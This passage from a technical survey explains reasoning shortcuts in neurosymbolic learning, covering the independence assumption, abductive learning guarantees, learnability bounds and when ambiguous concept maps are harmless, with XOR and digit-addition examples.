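This is 1 only if both terms in the bracket are 0, since neither can be negative. The term pq is 0 only if one of the bits is certainly 0, and (1 − p)(1 − q) is 0 only if one is certainly 1. The only optima are therefore (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without independence, every mixture of the two vectors would also be optimal.

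For OR with label 1, the probability of the label is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1 exactly when p = 1 or q = 1, and the other bit can then have any probability. In the driving example, the extractor can give "stop" probability 1 when a pedestrian has probability 1 and a red light is uncertain, but not when it is uncertain which of the two hazards is present. With p = q = 0.5, it gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75.

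The same reasoning works for any rule. An independent extractor multiplies the concepts' probabilities, so if each value in a combination has nonzero probability, the combination does too, and it must give the correct label. The extractor can therefore be uncertain about a concept only if all of that concept's possible values give the same label, whatever possible values the other concepts take.

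| Rule and label | Fitting distributions | Fitting independent distributions |
|---|---|---|
| XOR is 1 | any mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0) | one of the two, with certainty |
| OR is 1 | any mixture of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | one bit certainly 1, the other free |
| Sum of two digits is 8 | any mixture of nine pairs | one of the nine, with certainty |
| Sum of two digits is odd | any mixture of 50 pairs | one digit certainly even, the other certainly odd |

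Assuming that concepts are independent does not remove any deterministic shortcut, because a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single concept vector always satisfies the assumption. For XOR and addition, the assumption does remove every optimum that is not deterministic, so an optimal model must commit to one concept vector even though the label does not favour the intended one.

Initialization can determine which concept values the extractor outputs. For XOR with label 1, the derivative of the label's probability is 1 − 2q with respect to p and 1 − 2p with respect to q. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, training raises p and lowers q until the extractor outputs (1, 0). From p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, it moves to (0, 1). At p = q = 0.5, both derivatives are zero, so this input provides no gradient for training.

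Moving from one optimum to the other later is difficult because any gradual change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) must pass through a point where p = q. At that point the label has probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, so the loss rises from 0 to at least 0.69. Without the independence assumption, the extractor could shift probability from one vector to the other while the loss stayed at 0.

These results concern a single input. An extractor that treats concepts as independent can still make different definite predictions for images with the same true concepts, like the one that predicted a pedestrian by day and a red light by night, so its concept map may be uncertain.

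### The dispute over independence

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that a model with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. The XOR calculation is a small example. They conclude that such a model cannot be aware of its own shortcuts, meaning that its probabilities do not show that other concepts would fit the labels equally well. An earlier paper, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), argued that assuming independence can hinder learning and prevent models from representing uncertainty correctly.

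Suppose that a shared network reads both bits of an XOR, so that only the intended map and the flip fit the labels. An equal mixture of the two maps predicts every label with certainty but gives each bit a probability of 0.5, from which a developer could see that the labels do not determine the bits. If the model treats the concepts as independent, however, bit probabilities of 0.5 reduce the probability of every label to 0.5. To fit the labels, the network has to give each bit a probability of 0 or 1, whether it has learned the intended map or the flip.

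Independence can also exclude the true extractor when an image leaves the concepts unclear. Suppose that a blurred red shape at night is a traffic light half the time and a pedestrian in a red coat the other half, and that drivers always stop. The true distribution gives probability one half to each hazard alone and zero to both or neither. An independent extractor cannot reproduce this distribution. To fit the labels, it must assign probability 1 to at least one hazard, even though each is absent from half of these images.

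*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the claim about learning. It shows that the Semantic Loss is a special case of *disjunctive supervision*, in which a learner is told that one of several answers is correct but not which one. Such training can have a winner-take-all effect, in which an answer that is slightly ahead gains most of the additional probability.

The effect is easy to see in a network that has a separate score for each concept vector and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Suppose the label is 8, and the network gives (3, 5) a probability of 0.3, (8, 0) a probability of 0.1 and the other pairs that sum to 8 a probability of zero. Training raises the score of each of these pairs at a rate proportional to the pair's current probability, so the score of (3, 5) rises three times as fast as that of (8, 0), and the gap between them widens.

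In the paper's experiments, the independence assumption helped learning and avoided this effect. This is consistent with the XOR calculation, which concerns the possible end points of training on one input. An independent extractor still ends with a single answer for XOR, so the reported benefit must come from how learning proceeds across a data set.

The paper also attributes the conclusions of the 2024 work to a non-standard version of the Semantic Loss that leaves out negative examples, and argues that these conclusions do not carry over directly to standard neuro-symbolic systems. For XOR, negative examples would be pairs with the label 0. Without them, a network that outputs (1, 0) for every input fits all the data, which makes learning look worse than it is. Adding them makes the network's output depend on its input but does not change which independent distributions fit an input with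 the label 1. The criticism therefore weakens the argument that independence hinders learning but does not affect the 2025 theorem about uncertainty.

The independence assumption also speeds up reasoning, and van Krieken and colleagues themselves describe it as a convenient simplification. Summing over all concept vectors takes exponential time in the worst case, as Marconato and colleagues note. DeepProbLog handles many practical tasks by compiling the rules into a compact circuit, which computes the probability of a label directly from the separate concept probabilities.

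Much of the disagreement over the independence assumption disappears once the task is specified. If each image has one true concept vector and the intended map is the only optimal one, the best extractor assigns probability 1 to a single concept vector for each input, and a model that assumes independence can represent that distribution exactly. DeepProbLog's concept score of 0.99 on digit addition is consistent with this. If several maps are optimal, the confidence of a model that assumes independence does not show the ambiguity.

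### Models that can represent dependence

A model can drop the independence assumption without storing a probability for every concept vector. For example, the ensemble method BEARS trains several independent extractors that all fit the labels and averages their predictions. For XOR, one network could keep both bits and another could flip both. Each predicts the bits with certainty and gets every label right. Averaging their predictions gives each bit a probability of 0.5 and the correct label a probability of 1.

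The 2026 overview also lists diffusion models, which build up their output in several steps. For XOR with label 1, the model could choose the first bit at random and then set the second bit to its opposite. The final bits depend on each other even if each step treats the remaining concepts as independent.

The ensemble in the table is a version of BEARS that also learns its rules. On the parity task, its concept score was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the two single models that learned logical rules. Its collapse score was 0.22, compared with their 0.80, so it left fewer concept values unused. On the sums, where there was no ambiguity to represent, its label score was only 0.76, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 for the single models. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the method's design, which gives up some accuracy to get better-calibrated probabilities.

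These figures are only indirect evidence about independence. The ensemble differs from the single models in its training objective as well as in its ability to represent dependence. Also, a concept F1 score measures whether the most probable reading is correct, not whether the model is uncertain about the concepts it should be uncertain about.

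## Guarantees for abductive learning and finite samples

The results on probabilistic outputs assume infinite data and an extractor that fits it perfectly. Real training uses finitely many examples, and abductive learning can also train on its own incorrect concept labels.

### The training loop and its wrong proposals

Each round of abductive training uses the rules to find the *candidates*, all the concept vectors consistent with the label, and trains the network on one of them as if a person had labelled the images that way. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing that candidate.

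Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, and the network predicts (8, 5), which sums to 13. Nine digit pairs sum to 8. Changing one digit of the prediction gives either (3, 5) or (8, 0), so a method that picks the pair with the fewest changes can't distinguish between them. A method that picks the most probable pair can also go wrong. If the network gives the left image an 80% chance of being an 8 and a 10% chance of being a 3, and the right image a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 15% chance of being a 0, then (8, 0) has probability 0.12 and (3, 5) has 0.06. The network then trains on the 3 labeled as 8 and the 5 labeled as 0, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round.

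Choosing a candidate at random avoids this feedback and can still favor the correct digit. In digit addition, suppose an image of a 3 is paired equally often with each digit. The value 3 is always a candidate, but 4 is ruled out when the partner is 0, because the sum is 3, and 2 is ruled out when the partner is 9, because two digits that sum to 12 must both be at least 3. On average, random choice proposes 3 for this image in 14.7% of cases, 2 in 13.3% and 4 in 12.2%. A network that matches these frequencies gives the correct digit the highest probability, by a small margin.

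The small margin lowers accuracy. In the digit addition experiments of Tao and colleagues, a simple network reached 92.0% digit accuracy with random choice and 98.3% with the smallest change. When cursive Japanese characters (Kuzushiji) replaced the digits, the accuracies were 73.2% and 90.9%.

### A matrix built from the rules

Even if we ignore the other images in an example, a training image's position and the example's label give information about its concept value. Tao and colleagues collect this information in a matrix Q, with a row for each concept value and a column for each combination of position and label. Each entry is the probability that an image with that value occurs in that position in an example with that label. For digit addition, Q has 10 rows and 38 columns, because there are two positions and 19 possible sums.

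If handwriting contains no hint of the position or the label beyond the value itself, then for every image x and every column o

p(o | x) = Σ Q(j, o) · p(j | x), summed over all values j.

A network can learn the left side of the equations from the training data, because position and label are both observed. The rules and the frequencies of the concept values determine the matrix Q. Only the concept probabilities p(j | x) are unknown, and the equations determine them if Q satisfies the **rank criterion**, which requires the rank of Q to equal the number of concept values, so that no row is a linear combination of the others.

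The table works out two rules on two bits, where each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Rule | True bit | Left, label 0 | Right, label 0 | Left, label 1 | Right, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| XOR | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| XOR | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under AND, an image of a 0 never comes with the label 1, while an image of a 1 comes with it half of the time. The rows differ, so the rank is 2 and the rule passes. Under XOR, the label 0 comes from (0, 0) or (1, 1) and the label 1 from (0, 1) or (1, 0), so each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either label. The rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and the rule fails.

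Digit addition passes this test because its ten rows are linearly independent. Only the row for 0 has a nonzero entry for the sum 0. Among the remaining rows, only the row for 1 has a nonzero entry for the sum 1, and so on up to 9.

### What the rank criterion guarantees

Tao and colleagues prove a theorem about a training method that uses the matrix Q directly. The network outputs concept probabilities, Q converts them into probabilities of positions and labels, and training compares these with the actual positions and labels. If Q has full rank, the best network under this objective is also the best under ordinary training with concept labels. On digit addition, the method reached 98.0% accuracy with MNIST digits and 90.0% with Kuzushiji characters.

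The link to abductive training is weaker. When abductive training chooses candidates at random, the matrix method's loss is at most the abductive loss plus log m − log b, where m is the number of images per example and b is the probability of the rarest label. For digit addition with uniform digits, this constant is ln 200 (about 5.3). A network that ignores its input and uses only the frequency of each position and label has a matrix loss of at most ln 38 (about 3.6). The bound therefore does not guarantee that a low abductive loss brings the matrix loss below that of an uninformed network.

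Random proposals can favour the wrong value even when Q has full rank. In one of the paper's tasks, each example shows three bits, the third being the AND of the first two, and all examples have the same label. The possible vectors are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The rows of Q are (2/7, 2/7, 3/7) for a 0 and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) for a 1, so Q has full rank. But random choice proposes 1 for an image of a 1 in only 45% of cases, so a network that matched the proposals exactly would read every image as a 0. This calculation does not explain why Tao and colleagues nevertheless report 99.9% accuracy with random proposals on this task.

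The criterion also uses information beyond the labels. Suppose that 70% of the bits in an XOR task are 1s. An image of a 0 then has the label 1 in 70% of cases and an image of a 1 in only 30%, so the rows differ and the rule passes the criterion. The map that flips both bits still gives every label correctly. The matrix method can reject this map only because it is given that 1s are more common than 0s. DeepProbLog does not use this frequency and would fit the labels equally well with the correct map or the flipped one. He and Li object that the matrix requires full knowledge of how concept vectors are distributed, which is hard to obtain.

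Conversely, a rule can fail the criterion even though its labels determine the concepts. The XOR of three bits is among the failing rules in the paper's appendix. With full coverage and a shared network that reads each bit separately, only the intended map fits this rule. The rank is still 1, because the label depends on all three bits together and gives no information about any single bit. The criterion measures how much a network can learn from one image at a time, which matters most early in training, when its predictions for the other images are no better than guesses.

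### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Tao and colleagues tested the criterion on randomly generated rules. Each rule assigned one of two labels to a sequence of three, four or five bits and was either an "or" of "and" clauses or an "and" of "or" clauses. Most rules passed, and networks trained on these mostly reached high accuracy, while networks trained on failing rules stayed close to chance. However, the methods that choose the most probable candidate or the smallest change did slightly better than chance on one group of failing rules. They also did slightly worse than the other methods on one group of passing rules, which the researchers attribute to the large number of candidates.

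The criterion also predicted a failure on handwritten equations. The network was trained on correct equations of five to seven symbols, without labels for the individual symbols. Binary addition has four symbols (0, 1, plus and equals) and a matrix of rank 4, and accuracy on MNIST digits was about 99%. Decimal addition has 12 symbols but a matrix of rank only 7, and the matrix method's accuracy fell below 50%. In experiments with bases from 2 to 10, the drop began above base 5. Other researchers had already learned the decimal version by assuming that images of the same symbol resemble one another, which is information the matrix leaves out.

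### Knowledge complexity

In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) measure a knowledge base by how many concept vectors it rules out. Let C be the number of possible concept vectors. The *knowledge complexity* D is the average number of these that contradict the label, taken over the training distribution. The true vector never contradicts the label, so D is at most C − 1. The difference C − D is the average number of vectors consistent with the label.

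For XOR with uniform bits, two of the four vectors contradict each label, so D = 2 and the maximum is 3. For addition with uniform digits, a sum that comes from n pairs has probability n/100 and leaves n pairs that fit. The average number of fitting pairs is

(2 × (1² + 2² + … + 9²) + 10²) / 100 = 670 / 100 = 6.7,

so D = 93.3 and the maximum is 99.

D depends on the data as well as the rule. If a model is trained on addition using only pairs of digits that sum to 0, D is 99, and if it is trained only on pairs that sum to 9, D is 90. Yang and colleagues also bound the error in estimating D from a sample. With 30,000 pairs of digits, the estimate is within 0.78 of the true value with probability at least 95%.

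The table compares D with the number of optimal maps, assuming full coverage and uniform concepts.

| Rule | D | Maximum | Optimal maps, unrestricted extractor | Optimal maps, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two bits | 1.5 | 3 | 27 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| XOR of three bits | 4 | 7 | 65,536 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits | 93.3 | 99 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |
| 2C₁ + C₂, two bits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

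Only the last rule reaches its maximum, and only that rule identifies the concepts for an unrestricted extractor. Once each object has its own encoding, D can rank tasks in the wrong order. XOR has a higher complexity than OR, but a shared network can take a shortcut under XOR by flipping the bits, and it has no shortcut under OR.

D also cannot show why addition is identifiable for a shared network, because it is defined on one example at a time. When a 3 and a 5 have the label 8, eight wrong digit pairs also give that sum. But a shared network that reads this 3 as an 8 must also read it as an 8 when it is paired with a 0, and then no second digit gives the sum 3.

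### When the shortcut risk has no limit

The same paper measures the harm from shortcuts by comparing two losses. The *concept loss* is the average of −ln f(g | x), where f(g | x) is the probability the extractor gives to the true concept vector g. The *label loss* is the average of −ln of the total probability of all concept vectors that agree with the label. The **shortcut risk** is the concept loss minus the label loss on the training set.

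For the half-trained extractor that gave (3, 5) a probability of 0.72 and the label 8 a probability of 0.74, the concept loss is 0.33 and the label loss is 0.30, so the risk is 0.03. If the extractor instead gives (8, 0) a probability of 0.98 and (3, 5) a probability of 0.01, the label loss falls to 0.01 but the concept loss rises to 4.61, so the risk is about 4.6. The risk grows without limit as the probability of (3, 5) approaches 0.

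Yang and colleagues prove that, if the extractor can learn any function and D is below C − 1, some extractor has a label loss of 0 and an infinite shortcut risk. When D is that low, some label fits at least two concept vectors, so the extractor can output a wrong one with probability 1, like the earlier extractor that outputs (8, 0) for every sum of 8. The true vector then has probability 0 for the misread inputs, and −ln 0 is infinite.

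The published proof assumes the extractor misreads every input. This is not always possible, since in addition only (0, 0) sums to 0, but the proof works if the extractor misreads just some inputs. The theorem covers addition when the extractor reads both images together, but not when it encodes each digit separately, because a per-digit encoder cannot learn every function. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest raising D by adding more specialised constraints to the knowledge.

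Restricting the extractor makes the risk finite. Yang and colleagues derive two bounds on the expected risk:

- **Label smoothing** keeps the largest probability at most η times the smallest. The risk is then at most ½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C.
- **Pre-training** keeps the probability of every wrong vector below ε. The risk is then at most ½ ln(C − D) plus a term that vanishes as ε approaches 0.

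With a finite training set of N examples, both bounds gain terms that shrink as 1/√N and a term for the flexibility of the extractor.

An extractor can have a small shortcut risk without learning the concepts. One that gives all 100 pairs of digits the same probability satisfies the smoothing assumption with η = 1, and its shortcut risk on addition is only 1.8, well within the bound of 3.3. He and Li also raise this objection. The pre-training bound can be weaker than the bound that follows directly from its assumption. With ε = 0.001, the true pair must have a probability of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901, so the concept loss is at most 0.10, and the shortcut risk cannot exceed the concept loss. The theorem only bounds the shortcut risk by about 0.95.

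### How the choice of candidate changes the bound

In abductive learning, a *distance function* measures how far each candidate is from the network's prediction, and the loop trains the network on the nearest one. Yang and colleagues define the shortcut risk of abductive learning as the concept loss minus the loss on the chosen candidates.

With a distance of 0 for every candidate, the choice is random. They prove that the risk is then lower than the ordinary shortcut risk by at least

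(ln C / (C − 1)) × (C − D − 1).

For addition with uniform digits, this is about 0.27. They conclude that abductive learning is less prone to shortcuts. However, a given network has the same concept loss in both definitions. The risk is lower only because the definition subtracts the loss on random candidates, which is higher than the label loss.

Random candidates change what an unrestricted extractor learns. The optimal extractor spreads its probability evenly over all the pairs that agree with the label. For a 3 and a 5, whose sum is 8, each of the nine possible pairs gets probability 1/9. The extractor doesn't put all its probability on (8, 0), but it doesn't learn to prefer (3, 5) either.

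A better distance function gives a stronger result. Let ρ be the highest probability with which the method chooses any particular wrong vector. Under the smoothing assumption, the expected risk of abductive learning is at most

η² × (C − D − 1) × ρ,

and the bound under the pre-training assumption is also proportional to ρ. If the method always chooses the true vector, the risk is 0, because training on the candidates is then the same as training with concept labels. The theorem thus moves the problem from the extractor to the distance function, which needs some source of information about the concepts.

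The experiments tested this on six versions of digit addition, each with 30,000 training pairs. The versions mix easy and hard sums in different proportions, so the average number of digit pairs that fit a sum rises from 7.4 at level I to 8.8 at level VI. All six are more ambiguous than addition with uniformly distributed digits. The table gives the average digit accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Level I | Level VI | Average of six levels |
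|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9% | 2.8% | 31.7% |
| Abduction, random candidate | 82.2% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Abduction, fewest changed digits | 80.6% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Abduction, network's own confidence | 89.6% | 4.0% | 58.0% |
| Abduction, confidence of a separate network | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The separate network had learned from the images beforehand and stayed fixed during training. It classified only 38% of the test digits correctly, but that was enough to choose among the few pairs that agreed with each label. Choosing pairs by the trained network's own confidence worked well when the sums left few candidates and failed when they left many. This is consistent with the risk in the loop that a wrong first guess reinforces itself.

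These results are noisy, with standard deviations above 40 points at some levels for the first three abductive methods. Many runs also failed to fit the labels. At level VI, DeepProbLog predicted only 25% of the sums correctly, so its low digit accuracy there is due to poor optimisation as well as ambiguity.

On the BDD-OIA driving scenes, the separate network raised concept accuracy from 77.0% with random candidates to 85.1%, while action accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.0%. DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 57.7%. According to the published counts, the 21 concepts are present on average in at most about one frame in six, so a network that predicted every concept to be absent would have a concept accuracy of around 83%.

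### One equation for every example

He and Li revisit uniqueness and take the sample size into account. They define the *concept risk* as the probability that the network misreads an image and the *label risk* as the probability that its readings contradict the label. A task is *learnable* if, with enough examples, minimising the label risk brings the concept risk as close to 0 as desired.

He and Li make the *clustering assumption* that the network gives two images the same output exactly when they show the same concept, so training only has to find which concept each cluster of images stands for. This gives a *derived constraint satisfaction problem* in which each cluster is a variable and each training example is a constraint, much like the equations Takemura, Inoue and Nishino give to their solver. He and Li prove that a task is learnable if and only if this problem has a unique solution.

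For a learnable task, they also bound the number of examples. Let B be the set of concept vectors that can occur and κ the probability of the rarest one. The concept risk is at most ε if

N > (1/κ) × ln(|B| / ε).

The proof asks how likely it is that the training set misses some concept vector:

1. A vector with probability κ or more is missing from N independent examples with probability at most (1 − κ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−κN).
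2. There are |B| vectors, so the probability that at least one is missing is at most |B| × e^(−κN).
3. If none is missing, the unique solution gives every concept correctly.
4. The expected concept risk is therefore at most |B| × e^(−κN), and solving for N gives the bound.

For addition with uniform digits, |B| = 100 and κ = 1/100. An error of 1% requires N > 100 × ln 10,000, or at least 922 pairs. This error is an average over possible training sets, and an unlucky set can still leave some digits undetermined.

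The bound can be too low because it doesn't count the examples needed to learn to separate the digits, which the clustering assumption treats as done. DeepProbLog, which had to learn this from the sums as well, was still below 70% accuracy with 300 pairs. The bound can also be too high because it requires all 100 pairs to appear, although nine well-chosen pairs can determine every digit for a shared network. This requirement matters more for larger tasks. If all 2²¹ combinations of the 21 driving concepts were possible and equally common, the bound would require about 40 million examples for an error of 1%, whereas BDD-OIA has 16,000 training frames.

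### When the solutions disagree

A task with several solutions may still determine some concepts. Let L be the number of concept values and d the number of values on which the solutions do not all agree. He and Li prove that, as the data grow, the average concept risk of the networks that fit the labels is at most d/L.

Their main test case is *modular addition*, where the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by k. For k = 9, the only ambiguity is between 0 and 9, because they leave the same remainder. The two solutions differ on two digits, and the bound is 0.2. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k. Its last column is the concept risk averaged over all solutions, assuming that every digit is equally common.

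| k | Solutions | Digits in dispute (d) | Bound d/L | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 144 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 28,800 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

For k = 10, the only other solution adds 5 to every digit and keeps the last digit of the result. It gets every digit wrong, so two solutions cause more concept errors here than 16 do for k = 6. This supports He and Li's view that disagreement is a better guide to concept errors than the number of solutions.

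The bound also depends on all values being equally common. If half of all images showed a 0 or a 9, swapping these two digits for k = 9 would misread half the images, although d/L is 0.2. Unequal errors can also arise during training. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies how to describe and reduce large differences in error between classes.

He and Li trained networks on these tasks with sample sizes from 10 to more than 10,000, using MNIST and Kuzushiji images. For ordinary addition, digit accuracy rose along with label accuracy. For small k, label accuracy rose with more data but digit accuracy stayed low.

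Two tasks that are unlearnable separately can be learnable together, because a value map then has to satisfy both. Remainders after division by k = 2 and k = 3 together give the remainder after division by 6, which leaves 16 possible maps and eight digits undetermined. Remainders for k = 3 and k = 4 together give the remainder after division by 12, and only the intended map fits. Image classification accuracy, averaged over the ten digits, was 38% after training on k = 3 alone, 48% on k = 4 alone, and 97% on both. Training on k = 2 and k = 3 together gave only 48%.

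The same experiments show that the clustering assumption is fragile. He and Li pre-trained their networks so that it would hold, yet the network trained on k = 3 read 1, 4 and 7 all as 7, and 2, 5 and 8 all as 8. These readings fit the labels but merge clusters, which the assumption forbids. The count of 28,800 solutions for k = 2 includes only one-to-one solutions. Without that restriction there are 19,531,250, as found earlier for the task of telling whether a sum is odd.

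Allowing clusters to merge does not affect ordinary addition with full coverage, because the intended map is still the only one that fits. In MNIST-Half, however, two shortcuts that merge digits also fit, although the theorem classifies the task as learnable.

On BDD-OIA, He and Li found 74,240 solutions that disagree on 15 of the 21 concepts, so the bound on the concept risk is about 0.71. The trained models ranked differently by action accuracy than by concept accuracy. An abductive method had the best action accuracy, 75.2%, with 66.9% on concepts, while a variant that trains on several candidates at once had 60.9% on actions and 88.4% on concepts. DeepProbLog scored 0% on concepts in He and Li's experiments and 57.7% in those of Yang and colleagues, so the two papers probably score concepts differently.

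### From a small label error to a small concept error

The uniqueness results apply when the label risk is 0, which real networks do not reach. For rules that pass the test with repeated values, Wang and colleagues show that as the label risk approaches 0, the concept risk is at most of the order of (label risk)^(1/k), where k is the number of images per example. The AND of two bits shows why the root appears. Suppose nearly all the bits are 0s and the network misreads 10% of them as 1s. The label is wrong only when the network misreads both bits, which happens in 1% of examples, so the concept risk is the square root of the label risk. With four images, halving the bound on the concept risk requires a label risk 16 times smaller.

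The table compares the four results, with the XOR of three uniform bits as a test case because the results treat it differently.

| Result | What it assumes | What it promises | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank criterion, Tao and colleagues | known concept frequencies; position and label depend on an image only through its value | training with the matrix recovers the true concept probabilities | fails, rank 1 of 2 |
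| Shortcut risk, Yang and colleagues | smoothed or pre-trained outputs | a limit on the gap between concept loss and label loss | D is 4 of a possible 7, so no limit for an unrestricted extractor |
| Derived constraints, He and Li | clustering; every possible concept vector has probability at least κ | concept risk below ε after enough examples if the solution is unique, and at most d/L on average otherwise | learnable |
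| Root bound, Wang and colleagues | independent images, one shared network, a rule that separates repeated values | concept risk at most of the order of (label risk)^(1/k) | holds with k = 3 |

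## When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

For some tasks, several concept maps fit the labels however much data the developer collects. If one network reads both bits of an XOR, the labels cannot distinguish the intended map from the one that flips every bit. The flip causes no errors in a system that only computes this XOR. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how else people and programs use the concepts.

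### A test for a set of tasks

Suppose that several tasks share the same concepts, and let βₜ be the function that gives the label in task t. A concept map α is *harmless* for these tasks if

βₜ(α(g)) = βₜ(g) for every task t and every concept vector g that can occur in it.

This is the equation for an optimal map, extended to every task that will use the concepts and every concept vector that can occur in use, including those missing from the training data.

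In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a matching result for training on several tasks at once. If extrapolability and determinism hold and all tasks share the same distribution of concepts, the deterministic maps that minimise the average loss are the optimal maps of a single task whose knowledge base joins all the rules with "and". The intended map minimises the loss of every task, so a map that gets any task wrong has a higher average loss. Adding a task can therefore shrink the set of harmless maps but never enlarge it.

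Adding a rule does not always reduce the ambiguity. The label for "are the two bits equal" is always the opposite of their XOR, so flipping both bits is harmless for both rules. The table shows what the flip does to other rules.

| Rule | Concept vectors with a wrong label after the flip |
|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 0 of 4 |
| Whether two bits are equal | 0 of 4 |
| AND of two bits | 2 of 4 |
| OR of two bits | 2 of 4 |
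| XOR of three bits | 8 of 8 |

Under AND, the flipped network reads (0, 0) as (1, 1) and (1, 1) as (0, 0), so it gets both labels wrong. It still correctly labels (0, 1) and (1, 0) as 0. The worst case is the XOR of three bits, where a network with perfect accuracy on the XOR of two bits could get every label wrong.

The same test works for digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the only one-to-one shortcut swaps even and odd digits (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on). The table shows how many digit pairs each rule still labels correctly after this swap.

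| Rule | 16 training pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 50 |
| Last digit of the sum | 16 | 100 |
| Whether the digits are equal | 16 | 100 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 0 | 50 |
| Product | 0 | 10 |

Every training pair has one low digit (0 to 4) and one high digit (5 to 9). The exchange preserves the sum of any such pair and changes all other sums by 10, so the network gets the right sum for 26 of the 50 ordered pairs with one even and one odd digit. For example, it reads 3 + 8 as 8 + 3, which is still 11, but it reads 6 + 7 as 1 + 2 and predicts 3 instead of 13.

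An error of 10 doesn't change the last digit of the sum, so the exchange is harmless for that task on all pairs. The exchange reverses the order of a low and a high digit, so the comparison is wrong on exactly the pairs where the full sum is correct.

Suppose the developer adds the comparison as a second label on the 16 training pairs. Of the 36 value maps that fit the sums, only the intended map and one shortcut also fit the comparisons. Each map raises the low digits of a group by some k and lowers the high digits by k. This preserves the order of the two digits in each training pair only if they differ by more than 2k. For the even digits, k must be 0 because 4 and 6 differ by 2. For the odd digits, k can also be 1 because the closest pairs differ by 4. The remaining shortcut maps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. Adding the product instead of the comparison would leave only the intended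 map.

### Shortcuts that merge concepts

The surviving shortcut maps both 3 and 5 to 4, so no later step can distinguish them. But a developer can undo the swap of even and odd digits by applying it again to the network's output.

The general condition concerns a new task with label function β′. Some rule can compute its labels from the learned concepts exactly when

β′(g) = β′(g′) whenever α(g) = α(g′).

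One-to-one maps meet this condition for every task, while maps that merge concepts meet it only for tasks that don't depend on the lost distinction. In the driving example, the ambulance must treat a pedestrian differently from a red light. If the extractor swaps the two names, the developer can make the ambulance safe by renaming the outputs, but if it reports "red light" for either one, the developer has to retrain it.

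Galván-López and colleagues give an example of merging in MNIST-EvenOdd, where a network reads every pair that sums to 10 as (8, 2). This requires an extractor that processes both images together. The network then maps eight of the 16 training pairs to the same vector. The digits in these pairs have products of 9, 16, 21 and 24, so no rule could recover the products from the learned concepts.

Merging concepts can still be harmless. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues note that a driving system may not need to know the type of obstacle on the road. If the rule is to stop for any obstacle, an extractor that reports cars, riders and pedestrians all as "other obstacle" never causes a wrong action. The merging becomes harmful when someone adds a rule that treats riders differently from parked cars.

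### Concepts identified up to renaming

When a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, nothing connects an output to a name. The seventh output of a digit network is just the seventh output, and requiring it to mean "7" would be arbitrary. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore define the goal for such models as a class of equivalent solutions. Let β* be the true rule and β the learned one. A model has the *intended semantics* if there is a permutation π of the concepts and an invertible function ψᵢ on the values of each concept such that

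α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P reorders the concepts according to π, and ψ applies each ψᵢ to its own concept. The extractor may reorder the concepts and rename their values, as long as the learned rule undoes both changes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g, so all these models also predict correctly on combinations missing from training.

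Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this is an equivalence relation, so any two models in the class are translations of each other. They count the models in the class by multiplying the number of ways to rename the values of each concept by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. Two bits give 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 models, and two digits give 2! × 10! × 10!, or about 2.6 × 10¹³. One object in their Clevr data set has eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, which gives 1,935,360. Only material and size can be swapped, because they have the same number of values.

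The definition excludes merging maps and some one-to-one maps that mix concepts. Suppose the extractor for the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" swaps the scenes "pedestrian only" and "both" and reads the other two correctly. No information is lost, but the output "red light" means that exactly one of the two hazards is present. A developer could restore the concepts with a lookup table of whole scenes, but not by renaming concepts one at a time.

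A learned rule can adapt to a renaming of the concepts. If a network flips both bits and the label is their AND, the model can still get every label right by learning a rule that outputs 1 for (0, 0) and 0 otherwise. With a fixed AND rule, the same flip produces wrong labels, which training penalises. When the rules are fixed, the only renamings that survive training with full coverage are symmetries of the knowledge.

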